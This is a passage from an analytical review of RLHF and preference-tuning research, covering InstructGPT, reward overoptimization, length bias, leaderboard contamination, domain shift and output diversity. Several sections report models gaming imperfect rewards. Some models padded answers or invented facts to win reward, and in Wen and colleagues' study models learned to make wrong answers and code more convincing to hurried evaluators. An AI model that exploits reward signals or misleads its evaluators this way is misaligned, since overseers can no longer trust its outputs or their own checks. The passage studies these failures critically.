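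Stiennon and colleagues also had labellers rate the summaries on seven-point scales. The RLHF models beat the SFT models on coherence, on accuracy (whether the post supports what the summary claims) and most clearly on coverage of the important points. Labellers gave the top overall mark to 45% of the larger RLHF model's summaries, 20% of the SFT model's and 23% of those written by the original posters. The gain in accuracy is evidence that the RLHF models make better use of a supplied text, but the gain in coverage is harder to interpret because a longer summary has room to cover more.

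The raters in this study were not independent of the training. The researchers taught them what counts as a good summary and gave them regular feedback. The raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). So through RLHF the models learned one team's carefully specified idea of a good summary and applied it to new posts. Every prompt made the same request, so the study can't show whether a model adapts to who is asking or why.

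### InstructGPT on new customers and new raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, which extended the method to the prompts OpenAI's customers submitted. The researchers started from GPT-3, a base model, and hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. SFT used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000 and the reinforcement learning 31,000. The researchers split the data by customer, so no customer's prompts appeared in both training and the test.

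The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 received a prefix of examples that put it into an instruction-following mode. Both figures combine the effects of SFT and RLHF. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the SFT model of the same size is more relevant to preference tuning, but some of that advantage could come from a wider range of requests, since the later stages used more prompts than SFT did.

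The test prompts favoured InstructGPT in one respect, because customers had written them for earlier instruction-following models. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly.

Two tests checked whether the results depended on particular raters. In the first, new labellers who had produced no training data and had not taken the original group's screening test compared InstructGPT with GPT-3. They preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original labellers. In the second, the original labellers were divided into five groups, and reward models were trained on four groups at a time and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out labellers with 69.6%. Two training labellers agreed with each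 other only 72.6% of the time, so there was little room to do better. The drop of under 3 points means that the reward models had learned mostly preferences that the labellers shared.

However, both groups of labellers came from the same vendors, and over 96% of the training data was in English. This test would not detect preferences common to that kind of workforce.

Held-out raters also can't supply context that the prompt leaves out. Like the original labellers, they have to guess what the customer who wrote the prompt wanted. The researchers told the original labellers to skip prompts where the task was very unclear.

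### Where the drop in invented facts came from

One of the best-known results for InstructGPT concerns tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarizing a supplied text. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of these answers, against 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the models, likewise told readers that they make up facts less often than GPT-3. The table of results that OpenAI included in the post adds the SFT models, with all sizes combined:

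| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts in tasks limited to the prompt (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Answers appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

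SFT alone cut the rate of invented facts by about 34 points from GPT-3's 41%, and the rate then rose by about 9 points with RLHF. InstructGPT invented facts more than twice as often as the SFT models. Using the paper's other figure for InstructGPT, 21% instead of the table's 17.2%, would make the increase larger. The improvement over GPT-3 on this measure therefore came from SFT, and preference tuning undid part of it.

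Most of the improvement in appropriateness and nearly all of the reduction in toxicity also came with SFT. But on TruthfulQA, SFT slightly lowered the score and RLHF doubled it. So RLHF seems to have made the models less likely to repeat popular falsehoods but more likely to add unsupported details when working from a given text.

The labellers nonetheless preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model nearly three times out of four. A decline in faithfulness to supplied text could easily go unnoticed in the overall win rate, because summarization, questions about a given text and extraction together made up less than 9% of the prompts in the comparison data. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

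### RLHF against SFT on helpfulness and harmlessness

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) more directly compared RLHF models with the SFT models they were trained from. It used models built on Llama and on a Chinese version of it, and annotators compared their answers to held-out prompts. For the English models, annotators preferred the RLHF model on 62% of the harmlessness prompts and the SFT model on 5%. On the helpfulness prompts, the split was 44% to 30%. Excluding ties, the RLHF model won about 93% of the harmlessness comparisons and 59% of the helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4, as an automated judge, gave similar results.

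The difference between the two results suggests that the gain depends on what the preference data contains. About 42,000 of the 160,000 English comparisons used to train the reward model concerned harmlessness. The SFT model could recognize some harmful requests but was still easy to lead into harmful answers, so the harmlessness data had clear room to improve it. Some of the 62% may come from that data rather than from the preference objective itself.

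A high win rate on harmful prompts is also weak evidence of warranted sensitivity, because a model that refused every request mentioning poison could do well on them. The test would need to include harmless requests that sound dangerous too.

### When the reward rises and the answers don't improve

These results came from a carefully adjusted training method. When Zheng and colleagues used standard settings for PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm used in all three projects, the reward rose and the training loss settled as they should, but neither people nor GPT-4 rated the answers as better. The model had learned patterns that the reward model overrated. Its answers had become uniformly longer and, based on the probabilities it assigned to them, more predictable.

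Zheng and colleagues looked at the test pairs on which their reward models disagreed most with people. In the Chinese data, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that were notably longer and often contained invented facts. For example, when the prompt asked who the gymnast Zou Kai is, one answer correctly gave his birthplace and date of birth. The longer answer got both wrong and described a career he never had, but it scored significantly higher. In the English data, the reward model gave lower scores to answers that acknowledged a lack of information and higher scores to ones that sounded helpful but contained errors. Errors of this kind would teach a model to bluff, but these are the worst cases, so we can't infer from them how often such errors occur.

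A reward model's accuracy on a set of comparisons didn't show whether it was safe to train against, either. After 200 training steps, about a fifth of the full run, the reward models were roughly as accurate as they would ever be. But when Zheng and colleagues used such an early version in reinforcement learning, the results were poor. Limiting how far the language model could drift, with a stronger KL penalty, helped most. The penalty kept training stable for much longer, and the final recipe combined it with limits on the size of the rewards.

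In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a held-out reward model to observe this problem. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then tuned a language model against the first and scored it with the second. The two scores rose together at first, but the score from the training reward model later rose above the other, so part of the apparent progress came from exploiting that model's errors. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. The team also collected new human comparisons and retrained the models about once a week, so that the reward model could learn from the kinds of answers the latest language model gave.

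Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole course of the effect. Asking people to rate answers at every stage of many training runs would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the people. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, the proxies. The researchers then optimized a language model against a proxy and checked the answers with the gold model, which the optimization never used. They measured distance from the starting model as $d = \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

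$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a_1 - b_1 d), \qquad G_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a_2 - b_2 \log d)$$

Best-of-$n$ draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. $a$ describes how quickly optimization improves the answers at first, and $b$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping point, $d = a_1/(2b_1)$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{a_2/b_2 - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. For instance, if $a_1 = 1$ and $b_1 = 0.1$, the gain peaks at $d = 5$ and falls to zero at $d = 10$, while the proxy score keeps rising. The peak gain was higher with larger proxies.

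This experiment treats the gold model, which labelled the proxy's training data, as correct by definition. The curves can therefore measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not any error in the gold model itself.

### Whether approval follows correctness

Suppose a model answers a share $c$ of questions correctly, and raters accept a share $t$ of its right answers and a share $f$ of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is then

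$$A = c\,t + (1 - c)\,f$$

Training can raise approval by making more answers correct, by making correct answers easier to recognize, or by making wrong answers more convincing. If half the answers are correct ($c = 0.5$) and raters accept 80% of those ($t = 0.8$), then raising the share of wrong answers they accept ($f$) from 0.45 to 0.70 raises approval from 62.5% to 75%. But the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 64% to about 53%, so the model is less safe to rely on.

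Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this on two tasks with known right answers. In the first, the model answered questions on long passages from the QuALITY dataset, about 5,000 tokens each. It had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. In the second, the model wrote Python solutions to problems from the APPS benchmark. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

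Both starting models had about 7 billion parameters and had been through SFT on the task. For question answering, Wen and colleagues ran RLHF twice, with different reward models. One was trained on people's judgements, made without a time limit, of arguments about such questions, and the other on users' votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate human raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

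The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and 10 students who knew Python well. They judged 250 questions per task without knowing which model had produced each answer. The readers had three minutes and access to the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
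|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so the difference can't be due to one model facing harder questions. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

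Changes in the answers may explain this. Before RLHF, the arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were consistent and supported by invented statistics or well-chosen quotations. Wrong programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators resorted to running tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but the evaluator immediately saw that it was wrong.

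Wen and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. A few gullible evaluators could not account for the result, since error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three cases. Evaluators also put in at least as much effort with the later models. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. In the most useful control, which rewarded the models for actual correctness, correctness improved and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than after training on the imperfect rewards. The problem was therefore what the reward measured, not reinforcement learning itself.

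### Objections to the experiment

The most obvious objection is to the time limit. Most people take about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so a reader with three minutes has to rely on the model's argument. With an hour per question, the evaluators would surely have caught more errors. Wen and colleagues reply that Chatbot Arena users often spend about a minute on a judgement. The limit may be realistic for the ratings that developers collect, but the result doesn't apply to careful expert review.

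The programming experiment is closer to RLVR with a check that is too easy than to ordinary preference tuning, because the training used no preferences. The two-test reward correlated with human judgements about as strongly as one person's judgements did with another's (0.59 against 0.63), so it is a reasonable stand-in for a hurried rater. But the researchers built the gap between reward and correctness into that reward, so the two question-answering results are better evidence about RLHF.

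It is also unclear whether the question-answering model was given the passage. The description of its training data lists only the question and the answer options as input, but some of the model's arguments quote the passage. Without the passage, the model could hardly have learned to answer better, and arguing more persuasively would have been almost the only way to earn reward. Training on actual correctness did raise accuracy, so improvement was possible, but it may have been much harder than in normal use.

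Finally, the models were small even for 2024, and SFT for question answering used only 531 examples. Stronger models might find it easier to be right than to be persuasive when wrong, but they might also be much better at persuasion. We can't tell from this experiment which effect would be larger.

I would not read the study as showing that RLHF usually makes models misleading.

The safer conclusion is that approval can rise without a gain in correctness when raters lack the time or means to check an answer. The InstructGPT figures fit this, since labellers preferred a model that added more unsupported facts than its SFT version did, but nobody measured how many of those facts the labellers overlooked.

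### Length and style

Length explained a third of the RLHF advantage in summarization. Zheng and colleagues found that length was also associated with both the reward models' worst errors and collapsed training runs. Under every variant of PPO they tried, answers grew longer early in training, and they suspected that a bias in the reward model was the cause.

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that longer answers accounted for most of the increase in reward during RLHF. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they still got most of the improvement over SFT in their evaluations. A higher win rate is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to respond to a situation if rewarding length alone can produce it.

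A common remedy is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit a statistical model that predicts each preference from the identity of the two systems, the difficulty of the prompt and the difference in length, then compute the win rate it predicts when the length difference is zero. The adjusted ranking agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena's ranking than the raw ranking did.

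Correcting for length can remove too much. A model should get credit for giving the nurse more detail than the child, but an average correction treats that extra detail the same as padding. For context sensitivity, checking whether length varies with the request would be more informative than removing its effect altogether. The correction also doesn't account for other features of style, such as headings, lists and a confident tone.

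### When a public test stops being independent

Chatbot Arena has new prompts, new raters and no reward model, but Wen and colleagues point out that companies use its votes to train and advertise their models as well as to evaluate them. Once a developer trains on Arena votes, the raters behind its Arena score are no longer held out in any strong sense, even if the prompts are new.

A second problem, described by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, is that some companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each receive a score with independent random error, the best score will be, on average, about two standard errors above the true value.

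Access to data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In their experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a test with similar prompts. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but picking the best of many scores still biases the result upward.

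Model judges complicate the idea of a held-out rater. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated the answers that went into new preference pairs, and AlpacaEval 2, one of the tests that guided development, uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge. Both judges come from the same company and probably share some preferences, so a good score is weaker evidence than one from an unrelated judge. Olmo 3 Think's preference pairs involved no judge, so every human rater is new to that stage. For the largest commercial models, outsiders can't tell whether the people or models that score a new release also helped to train it.

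## Training experiments tested on unfamiliar domains

InstructGPT's raters judged new prompts, but those prompts came from the same kind of customer as the training data. A harder test is to tune copies of one base model in different ways, then try them all on a type of material that the tuning left out. "Unfamiliar" here means only that the material was absent from the tuning data. Pretraining data includes plenty of news and cooking advice, so a good result in the new domain may come from a skill that tuning brought out rather than taught.

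### SFT, best-of-16 and RLHF outside the training domain

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the Reddit summaries and comparisons from OpenAI's summarization project, then tested it on Reddit posts and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They compared an SFT model, an RLHF model and best-of-16, in which the reward model picks one of 16 summaries written by the SFT model. Best-of-16 uses the reward model without changing the language model, which helps separate the effect of having a reward model from the effect of training against one.

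GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one. RLHF beat SFT in both domains, and best-of-16 beat RLHF in both. All three systems did worse on news, and their generalisation gaps (the win rate in the training domain minus the win rate outside it) were about the same. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% on Reddit summaries to 71.6% on news summaries. People agree less about news summaries, so the reward model may not have got worse. SFT and best-of-16 had equal gaps, which suggests that the SFT model wrote worse candidates for news but the reward model still chose well among them.

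For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used models from an earlier project, AlpacaFarm. They tested the models on new requests generated in the same way as the training data, on the more varied AlpacaEval set, and on "sequential instructions", which contain several steps that build on each other. RLHF had the highest win rate on all three. The change in win rate from the first set to AlpacaEval was similar for RLHF and SFT, but on the sequential instructions RLHF's win rate fell much less than SFT's.

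That last result is the study's best evidence that preference tuning helps more as prompts become less familiar. But it comes from one set of hard prompts and one base model. The RLHF models also tended to write longer answers, which may account for some of their advantage.

### Variety within one prompt and across prompts

RLHF also made the summaries less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts. RLHF greatly reduced per-input diversity, which is how much the 16 summaries of one text differ from each other, averaged over the texts. This held for both word sequences and meaning. RLHF slightly reduced across-input diversity, which is how much the summaries differ when one is taken from each text. A third measure, based on whether summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference.

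Low diversity across inputs matters for context sensitivity because a model that wrote the same text for every prompt would be ignoring the prompt. But across-input diversity alone can't show how much the prompt matters. The measure of meaning turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and takes one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs. If the embeddings have length 1, $\mu_x$ is the average embedding of the answers to prompt $x$, and $\mu$ is the average over all prompts, then

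$$D_{\text{per}} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\|\mu_x\|^2, \qquad D_{\text{across}} = 1 - \|\mu\|^2, \qquad D_{\text{across}} - D_{\text{per}} = \mathbb{E}_x\|\mu_x - \mu\|^2$$

The last quantity is how far the average answer moves when the prompt changes. It can't exceed $D_{\text{across}}$, so very low diversity across inputs means the outputs barely depend on the prompt. But if tuning lowers per-input diversity from 0.40 to 0.20 and across-input diversity from 0.78 to 0.74, the difference rises from 0.38 to 0.54, so the prompt accounts for more of the variation between answers.

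Kirk and colleagues found this pattern, with diversity falling a lot among outputs for the same input and a little across inputs. They interpret the small fall across inputs as a sign of "mode collapse", in which a model drifts towards one style whatever the input. They may be right about style, since summaries can follow the content of each text and still sound alike, but the fall isn't evidence that the summaries depended less on the text overall. Best-of-16 sampling also uses a reward model and didn't reduce diversity across inputs in wording or meaning, so using a reward model can't fully explain the fall.

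Theory predicts the loss of diversity among responses to the same prompt, because a model that fully optimizes the training objective magnifies small differences in reward when the KL penalty is weak. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms between which people have no strong preference. Such a model would still use one of them nearly all the time.

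When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty, the summaries got worse and per-input diversity fell further. The formula for the optimum implies that a heavier penalty should restore some variety, so it predicts the effect of practical training on variety poorly. Their diversity results come only from summarization. An initial look at the instruction-following models showed no meaningful differences, perhaps because the measures suit short texts.

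### Six training methods and a change from Reddit to news

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, ran a much broader experiment. They started from two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and compared SFT with five preference methods. Two of these were DPO and RLHF with PPO. The other three were:

- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable.
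- ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimization), which imitates the preferred answer while raising its odds against the rejected one, and needs no reference model.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which draws several answers to a prompt and rewards each one by how far its score exceeds the group's average.

The experiments covered three changes of domain: from Reddit summaries to news summaries, from questions on Reddit's AskEngineers forum to questions on AskCulinary, and from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence and physical harm. In the first two, GPT-5-nano compared each response with a human one. In the third, an OpenAI moderation tool checked whether the response was unsafe.

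The table shows Llama's win rates in summarization when all the tuning data came from Reddit. Each preference method started from the SFT model.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
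| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

DPO beat SFT by 30 points on Reddit posts and by 22 on news articles, so most of its advantage carried over to news. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless describe DPO as over-specialized because of its large gap. Of the two models, the DPO model is the better choice for summarizing news.

Developers can use the gap to see how far a test on familiar material will overstate performance elsewhere. If a developer tested the DPO model only on Reddit posts, it would win 90% of the time, but its win rate on news would be 58%. The same test would overstate the GRPO model's win rate on news by less than 4 points, although the two models are about equally good on news.

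A small gap can also come from poor performance on the training domain. PPO had the highest win rate on news, but on Reddit posts, where it was trained, it fell back to the level of the untuned model, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute partly to forgetting. The gap depends on the human summaries too, because a Reddit poster's summary and a newspaper's own highlights are not equally hard to beat. Llama had a gap of 29 points before any tuning.

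Not every preference method produced the gain on news, as ORPO did slightly worse there than SFT. SFT could also produce a similar gain without preference tuning. When Karouzos and colleagues mixed news examples into the SFT data, the SFT model won 57.3% of the time on news, about as often as the DPO model that had seen only Reddit data. Adding DPO on Reddit comparisons then raised that figure to 68.5%. This gain of about 11 points, made even though SFT had already covered news, is fairly good evidence that something general transferred from the Reddit comparisons.

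The size of the effect depended heavily on the base model. With SFT on news alone followed by DPO on Reddit comparisons, Llama's win rate rose only from 66.2% to 67.8% on Reddit posts and from 54.9% to 56.8% on news. The same training raised OLMo's win rate from 39.6% to 91.0% on Reddit posts and from 38.2% to 60.4% on news. OLMo became much better in both domains, but the gap between its two win rates grew from about 1 point to 31. Nobody has explained why the two models responded so differently.

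### Cooking questions answered by engineers

On the forum questions, tuning the Llama model on engineering answers barely changed how often it beat the human answer on cooking questions. The base model won on 61.4% of them, compared with 60.1% after SFT and 61.5% after DPO.

Karouzos and colleagues read the answers and found differences that the win rates did not show. One user asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. A model tuned only on engineering data answered that the vegetables soak up fat, which would otherwise run off the pan, smoke and perhaps start a fire. A model whose SFT data included cooking answers mentioned stock, gravy and flavour. The first answer is logical, but a cook would probably find it odd.

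They therefore wrote a second prompt for the judge, which asked it to consider whether the answer suited a cooking forum as well as whether it was helpful. These are the results for Llama on the cooking questions:

| Training | Standard judge | Domain-aware judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on engineering | 60.1% | 57.1% | −3.0 |
| SFT and DPO on engineering | 61.5% | 57.6% | −3.8 |
| SFT on cooking | 64.9% | 61.5% | −3.5 |
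| SFT on cooking, DPO on engineering | 64.7% | 61.9% | −2.8 |
| SFT on both, DPO on engineering | 58.8% | 60.9% | +2.1 |
| SFT and DPO on a larger model's cooking answers | 75.5% | 79.0% | +3.5 |

The models trained only on engineering scored 3 to 4 points lower with the domain-aware judge, as expected if the standard judge had overlooked their style. But a model trained on real cooking answers lost just as much. The domain-aware judge may partly have rewarded polish, since its prompt called for a "professional culinary persona" and real forum users often write casually. The experiment does show that a judge's instructions can change which model looks better, because the model with mixed SFT data ranked below the engineering-only model with the standard judge but above it with the domain-aware one.

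Comparing the judge's choices with people's did not reveal this problem. On 60 answers per forum, the standard judge agreed with individual human annotators 62 to 80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The annotators needed no expertise in either field and, like the judge, were asked which response was more helpful, so they had no reason to mark an answer down for sounding like an engineer.

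### Refusing a different kind of harm

The safety results vary even more. Before tuning, Llama gave a safe answer to 38.4% of the cybercrime requests and 32.9% of the violence requests. SFT on cybercrime data alone raised the rate for violence requests only to around 40%, and GRPO with a cybercrime reward model left it at 39.5%. Little transferred, but the GRPO model had also learned little about cybercrime itself, giving safe answers to only 43.9% of those requests. The dataset may be part of the reason, because its comparisons record which of two answers is safer, and the safer one can still be harmful.

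KTO did much better on OLMo. When it was applied directly to the base model with cybercrime labels, the trained model gave safe answers to 74.5% of cybercrime requests and 76.5% of violence requests. With DPO applied the same way, the figures were 55.2% and 58.1%.

In another experiment on OLMo, SFT on a larger model's safe answers to violence requests brought the safety scores to 99.8% for cybercrime and 95.6% for violence. DPO on comparisons built from the same answers then lowered them to 74.5% and 63.1%. KTO and ORPO kept both scores above 95%, and DPO did not cause a similar drop on Llama. As with the earlier harmlessness ratings, a model could score 100% by refusing everything.

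### High win rates for a shared template

Karouzos and colleagues got their highest news scores by having a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, write summaries of news articles and labelling each one as preferred to the human summary. The smaller Llama then won 83.4% of news comparisons after SFT on the larger model's summaries and 78.5% after SFT and DPO. A tenth of the synthetic data gave almost the same result (77.1% after DPO).

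The larger model's style was not the main reason for this success. The DPO model trained instead on the larger model's summaries of Reddit posts won only 62.9% on news.

But the summaries had started to sound the same. Summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football all began "The article discusses" and went on to report what "the author" described or advised. By exact matching, about 10% of the summaries followed this template, close to the larger model's rate of 10.5%. The rate was about 0.2% both in human summaries and in those from a model trained on Reddit data. Kirk and colleagues worried about this sameness across inputs, but here it was in the phrasing, since each summary still reported what its article contained.

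Diversity among responses to the same prompt almost disappeared after training on the larger model's summaries. The embedding measure of diversity was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit data, and 0.07 after either SFT or DPO on the larger model's summaries. The collapse occurred with SFT alone, so the preference objective can't have caused it. PPO and GRPO models trained with the synthetic data kept more diversity, at 0.22 and 0.25.

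The judge rated these summaries highest partly because it favored the larger model's writing. In a sample of the news pairs used for training, it chose the larger model's summary over the human one 96.5% of the time. It also saw only one article at a time, so it could not detect that the summaries of different articles were alike.

### Whether the loss of variety depends on the prompt

Answers should usually vary more when the request is for a poem than when a question has one right answer. Meta reported in 2023 that RLHF had taught its Llama 2 chat models something like this distinction. Meta tested ten factual and ten creative prompts, sampling 25 answers to each at a range of temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Over successive rounds of RLHF, answers to the factual prompts varied less and less even at high temperatures, while answers to the creative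 prompts kept much more of their variety. If this holds generally, preference tuning adds a form of warranted sensitivity. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a commentary on the release, drew on this result to recommend setting the temperature by context and raising it for creative tasks.

Nobody appears to have repeated Meta's test on another family of models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It measured variety in the outputs of 13 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. On TruthfulQA, the Think models' answers lost 79% of the base model's variety in meaning. On story prompts, the final Think model lost 63%. The direction agrees with Meta's finding, but the loss was 78% on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested questions of value, so it was not limited to questions with one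 right answer.

Meta's result is also in doubt because Meta measured variety by counting overlapping word sequences. In the stories by Olmo 3 Think, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Llama 2 models may likewise have written much the same poem in different words, and Meta's word-sequence counts would not have shown this.

In any case, preference tuning caused only part of the loss in Olmo 3, as the averages over all 15 tasks show:

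| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning on the base model only | | | | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep loss of variety in Think to its SFT data, in which only two models had written all the answers. This left little variety for DPO to remove. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources at SFT, so it had more variety to lose later. Instruct's first figure is a net change, because it started from the SFT version of Think and regained some variety before DPO.

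Other work also finds that the effect of each stage depends on the model and the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT can bring variety closer to a target, whether it starts too high or too low. In *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, SFT and reward-based tuning had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of finished texts.

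Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much by comparing the diversity of all answers with that of the correct answers alone. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers, so tuning had mostly removed wrong programs. The figure was 57 to 64% on the mathematics tests and 83% on IFEval, so on those tests tuning had also narrowed the range of correct answers.

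Consistent answers aren't necessarily right, either. Taking the most common of 16 answers usually improves accuracy, but on TruthfulQA it lowered every model's accuracy because the models consistently gave the misconceptions that the test was designed to detect.

### Training towards one point of view

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether tuning can weaken a model's response to its prompt. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with two options that reflect opposite ends of a cultural scale, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained separate copies of a model towards each end of six such scales, and kept all questions about work and family out of training.

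At first, the models could answer from either point of view when told to. As training continued, they increasingly chose the favoured option even when the prompt explicitly asked for the other one, and this extended to the work and family questions. SFT, DPO and RLHF all had this effect, so it isn't unique to preference tuning. With DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made the effect worse.

A model could fit this training data perfectly while ignoring any requested point of view, because the same side was right in every example. Real preference data mixes many values and kinds of request, so the experiment can't show how much flexibility released models have lost. The multiple-choice format also exaggerates the effect. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, although they began to lose that ability too with more training.

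In most of the failures, the model also couldn't identify which option matched the requested view. Dierking and colleagues took Llama-3.1 models that had almost completely lost both abilities and gave them a little SFT on identifying the matching option. On held-out questions, both abilities rose above 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained preference when the prompt didn't ask for a point of view. The SFT questions were worded much like the test instructions, so some of the recovery may not extend to requests phrased differently.

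## Factual accuracy and confidence before and after tuning

A model can lose variety and still become more accurate. To find out whether tuning improves accuracy, researchers need to test the same model on questions with known answers before tuning, after SFT and after preference tuning.

### Four small models, measured at each stage

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tuned the base versions of Meta's Llama-7B and three models from Pythia, a family of open research models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The training data were about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. SFT used only the preferred answers. Li and colleagues then tuned one copy of each SFT model with PPO and another with DPO. Every stage used the same dataset, which avoids the main problem with the Tülu 3 checkpoints, whose training data changed between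 SFT and DPO.

None of the five tests came from the training data.

| Test | What it counts | Average change from the base model | Where most of the change occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, 817 questions | Right option chosen from four or five | Accuracy down 25% | SFT |
| 1,152 stereotyped statements | "Yes" when asked whether it agrees | Up 150% | SFT |
| 983 morally wrong actions | "No" when asked whether the action is wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, with further gains from PPO and DPO |
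| 1,800 requests for private details | Details revealed despite an instruction to keep them private | Up 12% | PPO and DPO |
| Sentences that invite toxic endings | Toxicity of the worst of five endings | Negligible | None |

The percentage changes are probably relative. Li and colleagues report a 31% improvement on moral questions, where the fall from 56.8% to about 39% is roughly 18 percentage points, or 31% of the starting figure. If the TruthfulQA change is also relative, a 25% fall would take a model from 40% to 30%, not to 15%.

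Since SFT caused most of the decline on TruthfulQA, the result is weak evidence against learning from comparisons, but better evidence against using the preferred answers as a source of facts. Li and colleagues identified some comparisons that seemed likely to do harm. In one, a user asks for the best-selling candy in the United States and neither answer names a candy, so a model could not learn the fact from this pair, whichever answer the judge preferred.

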